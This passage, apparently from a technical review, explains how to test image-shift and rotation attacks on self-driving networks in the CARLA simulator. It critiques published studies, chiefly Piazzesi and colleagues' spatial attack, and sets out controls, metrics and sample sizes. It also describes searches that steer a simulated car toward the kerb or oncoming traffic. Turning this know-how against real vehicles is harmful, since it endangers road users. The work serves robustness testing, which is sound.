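Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets the tolerance. The angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5 and Chauffeur's published MSE of 0.06, the limit is √0.3 = 0.55, or about 14 degrees. For Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, the limit is about 18 degrees. The rule allows larger errors from a less accurate network, which can make a poor network look robust.

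At this tolerance, the tool reported 6,339 errors across the three networks. Fog caused 4,448 of them. The simple transformations caused 330, of which 56 came from shifts and 13 from rotations. These counts depend heavily on the thresholds. Across those that Tian and colleagues tried, the total for simple transformations ranged from 0 to 29,649.

The main objection to the rule is that a shifted or rotated road may require different steering. Tian and colleagues accept this for large rotations, saying the correct output is hard to define without knowing what the image contains. To reduce false alarms, they discarded any setting of a simple transformation that changed the average squared error by more than 0.03. They checked the reported errors by eye and judged 27 of the 330 to be false alarms, including one for a shift of 50 pixels along each axis.

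The filter suits a search for rare bugs but not a test of an attack. It discards shifts that make the network steer wrongly on nearly every frame, because they raise the average error, but a constant attack on a moving car needs that kind of shift. The 69 errors from shifts and rotations therefore aren't evidence that the networks resisted these transformations. They also don't show that any of the errors would have caused a crash, because no car drove on the outputs.

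### Camera position errors in newer models

Many newer driving models combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a grid that represents the street from above. The model stores each camera's pose, which is its position on the car and the direction it points. For each cell of the grid, the model calculates where that patch of street should appear in each image and reads the image features there. If an attacker moves the image, the model reads features from the wrong place, much as it would if the stored pose were wrong.

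Several studies from 2026 change the stored pose and leave the images alone. This reproduces the mismatch between picture and pose, but not the unfamiliar look of a shifted or rotated frame. *NCGR* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFormer, a well-known detector of this type, on the nuScenes driving dataset. For each sample, the test randomly changed the stored direction of some cameras by up to 15 degrees about each axis and their stored position by up to 0.1 metres along each axis. BEVFormer's overall score fell from 0.518 to 0.462 with one camera affected and to 0.280 with five. The score of CAPE, a detector that relies less on exact poses, fell from 0.543 to 0.332 with five. Fifteen degrees is a severe error, closer to what the light-bending film produces than to what a knocked mount does.

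Models that map the lanes can degrade as much. *MapLightning* (2026) reports that the nuScenes score of a method that projects images onto a bird's-eye grid fell from 26.7 to 12.8 points under the largest rotation errors, and to 7.5 under the largest position errors. The paper's own model stayed at 35.3 throughout, but its score could not have changed because it never uses the stored pose and the images were the same. The result shows that the model tolerates wrong calibration data, not that it can withstand an attacker who moves the image.

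Small errors can have a mild effect on planned paths. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the stored camera poses in VLG-Drive by 1 degree, its planning score on recorded scenes fell from 88.27 to 87.49 out of 100. At 3 degrees, about the angular error caused by a ten-pixel shift, it fell to 83.01. The score combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress and comfort. They rotated each camera's pose around its own random axis, which made the views inconsistent with one another, whereas an attack that shifts all the images equally would leave them largely consistent.

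Planners can react much more strongly when the cameras move, changing both the images and the stored poses. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) uses nuScenes images re-rendered as if the cameras had tilted or moved. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one for four camera-based planners and for AD-MLP, which uses only the car's own motion and no camera input.

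| Planner | Original view | Tilted +5° | Tilted −10° | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | Moved 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |

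AD-MLP has the lowest error in every column, so a low path error on this dataset is weak evidence that a planner uses its cameras well. The four camera-based planners differ far more from one another than the size of the camera movement would suggest. World4Drive was the most accurate of them with the original view but by far the worst when the cameras moved lengthwise, where its collision rate rose from 0.26% to 6.40%. VAD's results hardly changed with that movement. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026), which rendered identical CARLA scenes with different camera arrangements, also found that robustness depends strongly on the model's architecture.

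Hashimoto and colleagues then traced the large lengthwise error in their own model, an extension of World4Drive, mainly to the unfamiliar pose values rather than the unfamiliar images. With the moved images and the matching new poses, the model's path error was 6.61 metres. When they kept the moved images but used the old poses from training, the error fell to 0.51 metres, almost the same as the 0.49 metres for the original view.

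The nearly harmless condition is the one that resembles an attack, because an attacker who shifts the image also leaves the stored pose unchanged. Image shifts may still be harmful, however, because they change the view differently. Moving a camera one metre along the car changes the view of nearby objects but hardly changes the direction of distant ones, while a ten-pixel shift changes the apparent direction of everything in view by 3 degrees. None of these studies shifted the images while keeping the stored pose, the experiment that testers of spatial attacks most need.

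Other sensors can reduce the effect. In a detector that combines cameras with LiDAR, *FlowCalib* (2026) found that a sideways rotation error in the camera's calibration reduced accuracy only a little, while the same error in the LiDAR's calibration reduced it a lot. The detector evidently takes the positions of objects mainly from the LiDAR. A planner that relies on cameras for the lane lines would have less protection.

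## Setting up a test in a driving simulator

A simulated car can crash during an attack for reasons other than the moved pixels. The agent may drive badly even without the attack, the attack code may contain a mistake, or the crash may be due to chance. A good test procedure lets testers tell these causes apart.

### Choosing the agent and the routes

Wong and colleagues list nine open-source agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving agents. All nine use camera images, three also use LiDAR, and seven compare the car's GPS position with target points along the route. A spatial attack is most likely to succeed against an agent without LiDAR or GPS, and if the car stays on course, those sensors cannot be the reason. An agent with more sensors resembles a real car more closely, but if it resists the attack, the tester has to find out which part of the agent was responsible.

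Results from one trained network may not hold for others of the same design. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained the same network twelve times with different random seeds and report that its success rate in traffic could change by up to 42%. Of two copies that differed only in their seed, one collided more often and the other tended to stop and run out of time. To make a claim about a design, a tester should therefore attack several trained copies.

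The same paper introduced NoCrash, a commonly used set of routes. It has three tasks of 25 drives each, which share start and end points but differ in traffic (none, moderate or dense). Agents train in one town under four kinds of weather, and the benchmark reserves a second town and two more kinds of weather for testing. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination within the time limit without a collision above a set strength. Such a collision ends the drive, while running a red light counts in the results but does not end it. CARLA's original benchmark counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it hit something on the way.

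The best agent in that paper completed 97% of drives in the empty training town, but only 24% in dense traffic in the new town and weather. If an agent already fails three drives out of four, an attack can cause few additional failures. On an empty road, a car can stray a metre into the oncoming lane without meeting another car. Moderate traffic is a reasonable compromise, on routes that the agent usually completes and that include straights, bends and junctions.

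Piazzesi and colleagues adapted NoCrash for their attacks. Their four configurations ranged from a single right turn to several turns and crossings, with 15 or 20 other vehicles and 50 pedestrians. Any collision ended the run. They based the time limit on an average speed of 10 kilometres an hour, which allows three minutes for a 500-metre route. A car slowed to 15 kilometres an hour by an attack would still finish in time, so the tester should also record journey times.

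### Where the transformation enters

The simplest place to apply the transformation is in the code, just before the frame enters the network. Piazzesi and colleagues added two instructions there, one to generate the altered frame and one to convert it to the number format the network expects. This setup represents an attacker whose code runs inside the vehicle, and it allows any transformation, including a flow field. The tester must check whether the agent resizes its images first. If the agent shrinks an 800-pixel-wide camera frame to 384 pixels, a ten-pixel shift in the original becomes 4.8 pixels, so the report should state shifts in degrees as well as pixels.

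The tester can also apply the transformation at the simulated camera, by turning, tilting or moving it on the car. The simulator then renders whatever comes into view, so the image has no empty borders. CARLA's *Sensors reference* also lists settings for lens distortion and several wide-angle and fisheye lenses. This method suits tests of films or lenses placed over the camera, and of mounts knocked out of position. It is awkward for attacks that search for a new transformation on every frame, because the simulator must render a separate view for each candidate.

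The agent must keep its old calibration when the tester rotates the camera. Some agents read the camera's position from the same settings file as the simulator. If the tester changes that file, the agent also receives the new direction and may correct for it, which removes the attack.

Rendering a wider image combines some advantages of both methods. To allow shifts of up to 38 pixels either way on the 384-pixel frame, the tester can render an image 460 pixels wide and cut out a different 384-pixel window for each shift. Setting the wider image's field of view to 100.3 degrees keeps the focal length at 192 pixels. The simulator renders only once per step, the search can try every window, and no border appears.

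### Whether simulated time waits

By default, CARLA runs in asynchronous mode, in which the simulated world keeps moving while the agent computes. In synchronous mode, the simulator waits for a signal from the agent's program before each step. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* advises combining synchronous mode with a fixed time step, such as 0.05 seconds for 20 steps per simulated second. The step should never exceed 0.1 seconds, or the physics becomes unreliable.

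An attack test needs to run in synchronous mode, so that the simulation pauses while the attack searches for a transformation. Otherwise, the car keeps driving on an old steering command during each search and may crash because of the delay rather than the moved pixels. However, the test then doesn't account for the attack's computation time, since even a 3.9-second grid search uses no simulated time.

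The report should state the search time per frame beside the result. The tester can also run the attack with a realistic delay, applying each transformation to the frame that arrives 3.9 seconds after the one it was computed for. If the attack works only without the delay, it needs faster hardware or a transformation prepared in advance.

### Baseline runs and four conditions

Baseline runs with the original agent come first and also show which routes are suitable. The tester then runs four conditions on those routes.

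| Runs | What happens to each frame | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | It goes straight to the original agent | Blaming the attack for the agent's usual failures |
| No change | It passes through the attack code with the angle and shifts set to zero | Blaming moved pixels for an error in the attack code |
| Random | It undergoes a random transformation of the same size as in the search | Crediting the search with harm that any movement would do |
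| Fixed | It undergoes the same transformation as every other frame | Calling an agent robust because errors from frame to frame cancelled out |
| Searched | It undergoes the most harmful transformation found | Calling an agent robust because it withstood random settings |

The no-change condition is needed in addition to the baseline because installing an attack often means altering the agent. The library that Piazzesi and colleagues used passes only an image to the network, which also needs the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", so they rewrote the network's main function to read those two values from global variables. If such a change made the network read an old command, the car could miss its turn even without an attack.

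The no-change condition also corrects a bias in the choice of routes. If the tester keeps the routes on which the agent did well, some of those results will have been due to luck, and the agent will do slightly worse on the selected routes next time. The tester should therefore compare the attacked runs with new no-change runs, not with the runs used to select the routes.

The random condition should match the search in timing as well as size. Drawing a new random setting for each frame makes the shifts flicker from side to side, while a search may hold one direction for a second or more, which moves a car much farther. A better control replays the transformations logged on one route, in their original order, on a different route. This keeps the sizes and timing the same, but the settings no longer fit the frames. If the replay does as much damage as the search, then fitting the settings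 to the frames did not make the attack stronger.

The tester should choose the fixed transformation on drives separate from those used in the test. It should be tested in both directions, since a shift to one side leads towards the kerb and a shift to the other leads towards oncoming traffic. A slowly alternating shift is also worth adding if time allows, because it can produce larger swings than a constant one.

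The search also needs a goal that matches the failure of interest. For agents that output controls directly, Wong and colleagues lead the car off course by minimising

δ(v − v\*)² + ε(s − s\*)²

where v is the car's speed, s is its steering, v\* and s\* are the values the attacker wants, and δ and ε are weights. They used this formula to design patches, but it would serve equally well to rank rotations and shifts. A search that merely maximises the change in output might choose a harmless change in speed over a dangerous one in steering.

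### Logs and sample frames

The log should contain the angle, both offsets, the network's output, the control commands and the car's true position for every frame. It should also contain the network's output for the unaltered frame, which requires one extra pass through the network. The tester can then see whether the search altered the frame, since a search that finds no harmful transformation may return the original.

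Sample frames saved exactly as the network receives them reveal errors that aren't visible in the numbers. For example, a limit meant as 10 pixels may have been applied as 10%, or the colour channels may have been swapped. CARLA's y-axis points to the right, but many display programs reverse it, so a tester who relies on such a display may log a left shift as a right one. One saved frame per second is enough, or 120 for a two-minute drive.

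Camera images in CARLA usually arrive a couple of frames late, so the log should use the frame number attached to the image, not the number of the current step. Piazzesi and colleagues also recorded a video of every run and used the videos to confirm their logs. According to CARLA's *release 0.9.4* (2019), users can also search the simulator's own recordings for events such as collisions and replay the traffic around them.

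### What to measure

Completed routes are easy to count but give little information about how the car drove. The tester should at least record collisions separately from timeouts, because an attack that makes the car stop needs a different defence from one that makes it swerve.

CARLA's collision sensor can register an event on every frame for as long as two objects touch, so a car that scrapes along a wall for a second produces up to 20 events. The tester has to merge these into one before counting collisions.

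Red-light violations are meaningful only as a share of the traffic lights the car reached. If an attack makes the car crash at the first bend, the car runs no red lights, and a raw count would make the attack look safer than the baseline.

Lane deviation, the distance between the car and the middle of its lane, is the most informative measure for a spatial attack. A constant shift may hold the car a metre off centre for the whole drive without causing a collision or keeping it from its destination, so measures of collisions and completed routes can miss the attack. The signed average deviation shows a steady pull to one side, and the maximum shows how close the car came to leaving its lane. CARLA can also report each time the car crosses a lane marking, but it detects crossings from the road map, which doesn't always match the visible markings. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving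 in CARLA* addresses the same weakness in existing measures with a score for staying in the middle of the lane, avoiding weaving, keeping to the speed limit and avoiding collisions.

*AVFI* also measures the time between an alteration and the first traffic violation. If, by the geometry, a ten-pixel shift should carry the car to the lane line in 2.3 seconds, a violation after about that time is evidence that the shift caused it, while one after two minutes probably has another cause.

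### The driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard combines several measures into one driving score for each route:

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

The score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, which applied to the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked, hitting another vehicle multiplies the penalty by 0.6 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes 80% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48.

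CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* uses a different penalty:

penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

In March 2025, CARLA's developers replaced the 1.0 scoring rule because teams had learned to stop their cars early. A vehicle collision now has a coefficient of 0.7, so a drive that covers 80% of the route with one such collision scores 80 / 1.7 = 47. The scores under the two rules differ more as infractions add up. Under the 1.0 rule, a car that stops after 40% of the route with no infractions scores 40, while one that finishes the route with two vehicle collisions scores only 36. Under the new rule, the second car scores 42. The developers advise against comparing scores from before and after the change.

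Attacks with different effects can also produce the same score. A car that stops at 48% of the route gets the same 48 points as the car in the first example, which hit another vehicle. Multiplying the average completion by the average penalty also doesn't generally give the average score. If one route has 100% completion with a penalty of 0.5 and another has 50% with a penalty of 1, both score 50, but multiplying the averages gives 56. A test report should list the score, completion, penalty and infractions for each route.

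### How many runs

Suppose the agent completes 80% of its drives without an attack, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 70%. The usual standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. The number of runs in each condition is then about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 290

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the agent completes 97% of drives at the start, detecting a ten-point fall takes only about 110 runs, which is another reason to avoid routes on which it often fails. Comparing each of three attacks with the no-change runs creates three opportunities for a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the three comparisons raises the number of runs needed from 290 to about 390.

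The formula assumes independent runs. Piazzesi and colleagues ran each of four configurations 30 times per attack, which makes 120 runs, and used the same random seed throughout so that vehicles and pedestrians started in the same places. Even 120 independent runs would reliably detect only a fall from 80% to about 64%. Repeated runs of one configuration also tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1 (an invented but modest value), then 120 runs in four groups of 30 carry as much information as

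120 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 31

independent ones.

A fixed seed does not by itself make simulator runs identical. Codevilla and colleagues found CARLA 0.8.4 so variable that they reported averages over three runs, with a standard deviation of up to 8 percentage points. For version 0.9.11, CARLA (2020) describes a mode in which the simulated traffic repeats exactly for a given seed if everything runs synchronously. In a perfectly repeatable simulator, 30 runs with the same seed would give no more information than one.

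A test is better if the route, weather and traffic seed vary from run to run and every condition uses the same list of combinations, so that the tester can compare results pair by pair. At one traffic level, 25 routes, six kinds of weather and two towns give 300 combinations, although drives on the same route will still resemble one another. If the car fails only with the attack in 15% of pairs and only without it in 5%, about 155 pairs are enough to detect the ten-point difference.

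Continuous measures need even fewer runs. If lane deviation has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres between drives, about 63 runs per condition are enough to detect an average change of 0.2 metres.

A claim that an attack has no effect needs a margin of error. If the car completes 80% of 290 independent runs with the attack and 80% of 290 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rate is still ±6.5 percentage points. With 120 runs in each condition, it is ±10 points.

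With these numbers, a full grid search of 290 two-minute drives would take about a month on one processor at 5 milliseconds per query, while worst-of-10 would take about ten hours. A practical plan is to run worst-of-10 on every drive and the full grid on a small sample, to see how much worst-of-10 misses.

### What a test of the whole agent adds

Wong and colleagues show how much an attack's effect on the network can differ from its effect on the car. They attacked three Leaderboard agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in CARLA's Town 2, on a straight road and at a right turn. When not attacked, all three drove both routes without infractions. The attacker knew the network's weights but not the rest of the agent, and placed patches in the scene to stop the car or steer it wrongly.

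The stopping attack worked on all three agents. On TCP, the controls were a drive without a patch, a patch of random noise and a patch designed without correction for the simulator's lighting. None of these stopped the car, so neither an unfamiliar object on the road nor a carelessly designed pattern was enough. The researchers repeated the test three times with the same outcome. (Three successes out of three are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.)

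The steering attack on TCP and NEAT misled the networks but failed to steer the cars. On the straight road, the patches made TCP's network plan a path to the left, yet the agent sent no left-turn command. Both agents ignore the planned path and steer towards the next GPS target when the path points too far from it. A test of the network alone would have counted these attacks as successes.

To find out which part had protected the car, Wong and colleagues switched off the rules. TCP then left its lane under attack, but NEAT still made the turn, probably because of its controller. They also bypassed the networks and fed both agents a constant left turn. With the rules on, the cars stayed in their lanes, so an attack that only produced that output could not have succeeded there. From the routes, they calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible at at least 30%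 of the locations in Town 2.

Before a long search for harmful rotations, a tester of spatial attacks should copy the bypass and run a few drives with an artificially turned path. These drives show whether any error of that size can affect the car's steering. If none can, a result of "no effect" reflects the agent's rules and is not evidence about its network.

The GPS rule may protect less well against a small, steady shift because it acts only on large disagreements. A ten-pixel shift turns the planned path by 3 degrees, which may stay below the threshold while the car settles a metre off centre. Nobody has tested this on these agents. The study covers only two locations and uses patches instead of moved pixels. It shows that the rest of the agent can determine the outcome, but not how often this would happen under a spatial attack.

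### From the simulator to the road

A simulator reproduces the geometry of a spatial attack almost exactly. Turning the camera by 3 degrees shifts the lane by the same number of pixels in CARLA as on a real street if the lens and resolution match. Adversarial patches depend much more on light and colour. Wong and colleagues had to switch off lighting effects on their patches because simulated daylight bleached the colours.

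The network's response is harder to carry over to a real car. An agent for NoCrash is trained in only one small town, and Codevilla and colleagues describe the transfer of driving networks from simulation to reality as an open problem. A production car's network is trained on far more varied roads, and the result for a CARLA agent doesn't show whether that network would be less affected by a tilted horizon or would follow a shifted lane more closely and so drift farther.

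Small rendering effects matter too. CARLA darkens the edges of its images to imitate a lens. These dark edges move with the image if the tester shifts the finished frame, but stay in place if the tester turns the camera. A network could react to that difference, and running a few drives both ways would show whether it does.

There is a little evidence on transfer in the opposite direction, from the real world to a simulator, where an attack can keep some of its effect but lose much of its range. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, took a T-shirt pattern that made an object detector mistake a real person for a bird and put it on a CARLA pedestrian. It still worked, but only from a limited set of camera positions and angles, while a pattern designed inside CARLA worked from farther away.

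More realistic platforms exist. Wong and colleagues name Apollo, Autoware and PASS, but say researchers who use them have to build their own driving system and scenarios, which takes a lot of work and makes results hard to compare. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects CARLA to real hardware in stages, starting with software alone, then adding physical driving hardware, and finally a real vehicle. It supports Apollo, the open-source driver assistant OpenPilot and commercial cars such as the Tesla Model 3. The paper gives no measured attack results, so it does not show how well simulated failures predict real ones.

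The tester can first check whether the simulated result applies to a real car using only recorded road images and the network that will drive the car. The tester shifts the images by ten pixels and measures how far the planned waypoints move. If they move by about ten pixels, as they did in the simulator, the simulated drift is a fair prediction for a car with a similar controller. If they move by a very different amount, such as two or thirty pixels, the simulated result does not apply to that car, and the next step is a slow drive on a closed track with the camera turned by a few degrees.

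## What the experiments in the CARLA simulator found

Piazzesi and colleagues ran the best-documented driving experiment with a spatial transformation attack and found almost no effect. The simulated car completed 97 of 120 drives under the attack and 96 of 120 without it. However, their published settings suggest that the attack may have left most or all of the frames unchanged, in which case the result is not evidence that the driving agent can cope with moved pixels.

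### The study and its results

Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2021) presented the experiment in *Attack and Fault Injection in Self-driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* at SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. The *Learning by Cheating* agent drove each of four routes 30 times, with code from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox running just before each frame entered the network. A run ended at the first collision.

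The study also tested three attacks from the same toolbox that change pixel values and leave the picture where it is:

- The Basic Iterative Method changes the whole image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's loss, and keeps the total change within a limit.
- NewtonFool uses gradients to lower the network's confidence in its current prediction.
- HopSkipJump sees only the network's final decision. It starts from an image that already produces a wrong decision and moves it as close to the original as it can while the decision stays wrong.

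| Condition | Completed runs, of 120 | Collisions | Remaining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96 | 19 | 5 |
| Spatial transformation | 97 | 18 | 5 |
| HopSkipJump | 62 | 56 | 2 |
| NewtonFool | 20 | 99 | 1 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 120 | 0 |

The last column is the remainder after subtraction, presumably the runs that exceeded the time limit. The Basic Iterative Method made the car crash every time, so the agent depends on its camera, and the altered frames reached the network in those runs.

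The completion rate was 80.0% in the baseline runs and 80.8% under the spatial attack. If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change under the attack would be about −9 to +11 percentage points. This would rule out a drop as large as the 28 points that HopSkipJump caused, but not a drop of five points.

Every run used the same random seed, so the runs were probably not independent. If the simulator repeated exactly, all 30 runs of a route would end the same way, and each total would be a multiple of 30. The totals were 96, 97, 62 and 20, so the runs did vary, but the totals are not enough to tell by how much. If runs on the same route had a correlation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, the interval would widen to about 20 points either way.

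### A grid with one candidate

The settings of the attack are a bigger problem than a wider confidence interval. Piazzesi and colleagues allowed shifts of up to 80% of the image size and rotations of up to 160 degrees, but set the number of shifts and the number of rotations to one each.

The documentation for *art.attacks.evasion* in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes the spatial attack as a black-box grid search. One setting gives the number of shifts to try in each direction, and another gives the number of rotations. Both default to one, so a user who raises the maximum shift and rotation but leaves these counts alone gets a grid with only one candidate, like the one in the CARLA study. The grid that Engstrom and colleagues used on image classifiers had 775 candidates, and the attack's strength came from choosing among them.

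The documentation does not specify where in the permitted range a single value falls. If it falls in the middle, the candidate has no shift or rotation, and the attack does nothing. If it falls at one end, the shift and rotation are enormous. An end value is more likely, because such grids are commonly built with NumPy's standard function for evenly spaced values, which returns the lower end of the range when the requested number of values is one.

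An 80% shift in both directions moves the 384 by 160 pixel image 307 pixels sideways and 128 pixels vertically. The shift alone leaves only a corner of the picture in view, about 77 by 32 pixels or 4% of the frame, and the rest of the frame is empty. A rotation of 160 degrees then turns that corner almost upside down and may move part or all of it out of view.

It is hard to believe that the agent drove on such frames. With only the speed and the turn command, it might follow a straight road for a while. But the routes included turns, traffic and pedestrians, and the agent could not see where a turn begins, where the kerb is or whether a pedestrian has stepped out. Yet Piazzesi and colleagues observed stable driving, and the car hit something in 18 runs, compared with 19 in the baseline. In the same study, the car crashed in every run with pixel noise, although such noise normally leaves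 the road recognisable to a person.

The network probably received the original frames for most or all of the drive, since robustness to almost total blindness is a poor explanation for these numbers. The difference of one run between the two conditions is ordinary variation in the simulator.

### Waypoints treated as classes

If the single candidate was enormous, something must have kept it from reaching the network. A likely cause is that the toolbox treats the driving network as a classifier.

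The *Learning by Cheating* network outputs five waypoints, each with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate in the image. The modified agent arranges these ten coordinates in a row, the same form as the scores for ten classes. An attack that looks for a change of class will therefore check which coordinate is the largest.

The table shows what this means for two invented paths, one straight ahead and one that veers 4 metres to the right. Coordinates run from −1 to 1, with 0 at the centre of the frame and positive values to the right and down. The road is flat, and the camera is 1.4 metres above it.

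| Distance ahead | Straight path: horizontal | Straight path: vertical | Veering path: horizontal | Veering path: vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 8 m | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 11 m | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| 14 m | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 17 m | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The vertical coordinate of the nearest waypoint is the largest number in both cases, so the toolbox would detect no change of class, even though the veering path takes the car out of its lane. A horizontal coordinate would become the largest only if a waypoint lay about 34 degrees to the right. The nearest waypoint is normally the lowest in the image, and a network that has learned this pattern could keep the same "class" even on an empty frame.

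If the code instead passed the coordinates in pixels, the toolbox would have the opposite problem, because horizontal positions near the middle of the frame are around 192, more than any vertical position in a frame 160 pixels high. The "class" would then be the waypoint farthest to the right, and on a straight road a difference of less than a pixel could change which waypoint that is.

The documentation does not specify what the attack returns when no candidate changes the class. A grid search usually keeps the best result so far, and the natural starting value is the original image. If the toolbox works this way, it returns the original frame when every candidate fails, which would explain the stable driving.

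The toolbox may also reuse the setting it found for the first image on all later ones. If the candidate changed the class on that first frame, the network would then receive nearly empty frames until the car crashed or ran out of time. Otherwise, the toolbox would leave every later frame unchanged too.

The published settings and the documentation show that there was only one candidate. The claims that the toolbox returned unchanged frames and reused the first setting are inferences from the results and from how such a search would normally work. The source code could settle both points if the reader checks the right version. The description of the study's code lists version 1.2.0 of the toolbox, but the paper cites the documentation for version 1.5.1. A single frame saved from an attacked drive would also show whether the pixels had moved.

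The mismatch affects the Basic Iterative Method and NewtonFool less because they follow gradients. A change to the image that lowers the largest coordinate is likely to move the waypoints, even if that coordinate stays the largest. HopSkipJump, like the spatial attack, needs a change of class. It was the weakest of the three noise attacks, which fits this explanation, although an attack without gradients would probably be weaker anyway.

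### An earlier test with a different result

Piazzesi had already tested the same four attacks for his bachelor thesis at the University of Florence. He published the modified agent with the results of a smaller test.

| Condition | Completed runs, of 12 | Collisions | Timeouts | Red lights ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial transformation | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| HopSkipJump | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
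| NewtonFool | 3 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 0 | 12 | 0 | Not available |

The spatial attack appears to have lowered the completion rate in this test. All five failures in the 24 baseline and attacked runs occurred under attack, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the attack had no effect. The other three attacks gave completion rates similar to those in the larger study (50%, 25% and 0%, compared with 52%, 17% and 0%), but the spatial attack gave 58%, compared with 81% in the larger study.

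The two tests may have used different routes or different attack settings. An agent that completes 80% of its drives, as in the larger study, would have only about a 7% chance of completing all twelve baseline runs, so the routes in the smaller test were probably easier. The code's description doesn't give the size of the spatial grid, and a larger grid could explain the stronger effect.

HopSkipJump made the car ignore 9 red lights and NewtonFool made it ignore 13, so the routes had traffic lights. Under the spatial attack, the car completed seven drives without ignoring any. A camera-based agent can hardly do that with almost empty frames, so it must have received usable images in those drives.

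If the toolbox reuses the setting from the first frame, that could explain the results of both tests. In drives where the candidate changes the class on that frame, the car's perception would fail from the start, and the drive would fail before reaching many traffic lights. In drives where the candidate does not change the class, the frames would stay intact and the car would drive normally. This would fit the mixture of seven normal drives and five failures, with no ignored red lights. In the larger study, each route's 30 runs began in much the same way, so their first frames were probably very similar. In effect, four frames would then have determined the outcome of all 120 runs, and the candidate may not have changed the class on any of them.

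This is a conjecture, but others can check it against the videos Piazzesi published of the runs. If it is correct, the failed drives should go wrong within seconds of the start. If the car drove normally for a minute and then drifted out of its lane, the attack probably worked in some other way.

### Repairing the attack

A repeat of the experiment needs more candidate transformations and a better way to compare them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox would test as many combinations as Engstrom and colleagues' grid if it used 5 shifts in each direction and 31 rotations.

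The toolbox has a single maximum for shifts in every direction, set as a percentage of the image size, so a wide, low frame can move farther sideways than vertically. A limit of 3% allows about 12 pixels sideways, equivalent to a false turn of about 3.4 degrees, and about 5 pixels vertically. If the road is flat, raising the picture by 5 pixels makes a road point 20 metres ahead appear to be about 32 metres ahead. Studying sideways shifts alone requires other code.

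The change of class is also easy to replace. The tester can write a loop that applies each candidate transformation to the frame, runs the network with the current speed and command, measures how far the waypoints move towards the oncoming lane or the kerb, and keeps the candidate that moves them farthest. This method uses the network's actual output and always identifies a worst candidate, even if none crosses an arbitrary boundary.

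A tester who prefers to keep the toolbox can use a small wrapper to convert the waypoints into meaningful classes. For example, the wrapper could report whether the path at 17 metres is within 0.85 metres of the path planned from the original frame, or beyond that distance to the left or right. A change of class would then mean that the planned path has moved far enough to take a typical car over a lane line. The tester should also create a new attack object for every frame, in case the toolbox reuses the first setting, unless the test deliberately applies a fixed transformation.

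The original settings, an 80% shift and a 160-degree rotation, are still useful for checking the setup. If a tester applies both to every frame, the agent should fail almost at once. If it completes four drives out of five, the transformed frames are not reaching the network.

### A search that scores whole drives

Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) attacked a driving agent in CARLA before Piazzesi and colleagues did. In *SADA*, they changed the scene and the camera rather than the finished image, searching over settings such as the camera's viewpoint, the weather and the shape of the road. They treated both the agent and the simulator as black boxes. To their knowledge, they were the first to introduce adversarial attacks in CARLA.

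The method scores each combination of settings, μ, by a complete drive:

Q(A, E_μ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here A is the agent, E_μ is the simulated environment with settings μ, and r₁ to r_T are the rewards the agent earns at each step. The drive counts as a failure if Q is at or below a threshold ε. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. It draws many random combinations of settings and runs a drive with each.
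2. It keeps the combinations with the lowest scores.
3. It trains a generative network to produce new combinations that resemble them.
4. It runs drives with the new combinations and counts the share that fail, which the paper calls the attack fooling rate.

If 40 of 50 generated combinations make the agent fail, the fooling rate is 80%. The output is a distribution of harmful settings, so a tester can see whether failures cluster, for instance at low camera positions.

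Only the changes of camera viewpoint count as spatial transformations here. They change where the road and the other vehicles appear in the image, as a knocked camera mount would, though the simulator renders a new view instead of moving the pixels of an old one. Weather changes the colours in the image, while a new road layout moves things in it but also changes the correct path, so a failure there is an ordinary driving error on a difficult road. When a search varies all three together, a failure could come from any of them, so a test of spatial attacks would have to keep the weather and the road constant and vary only the camera.

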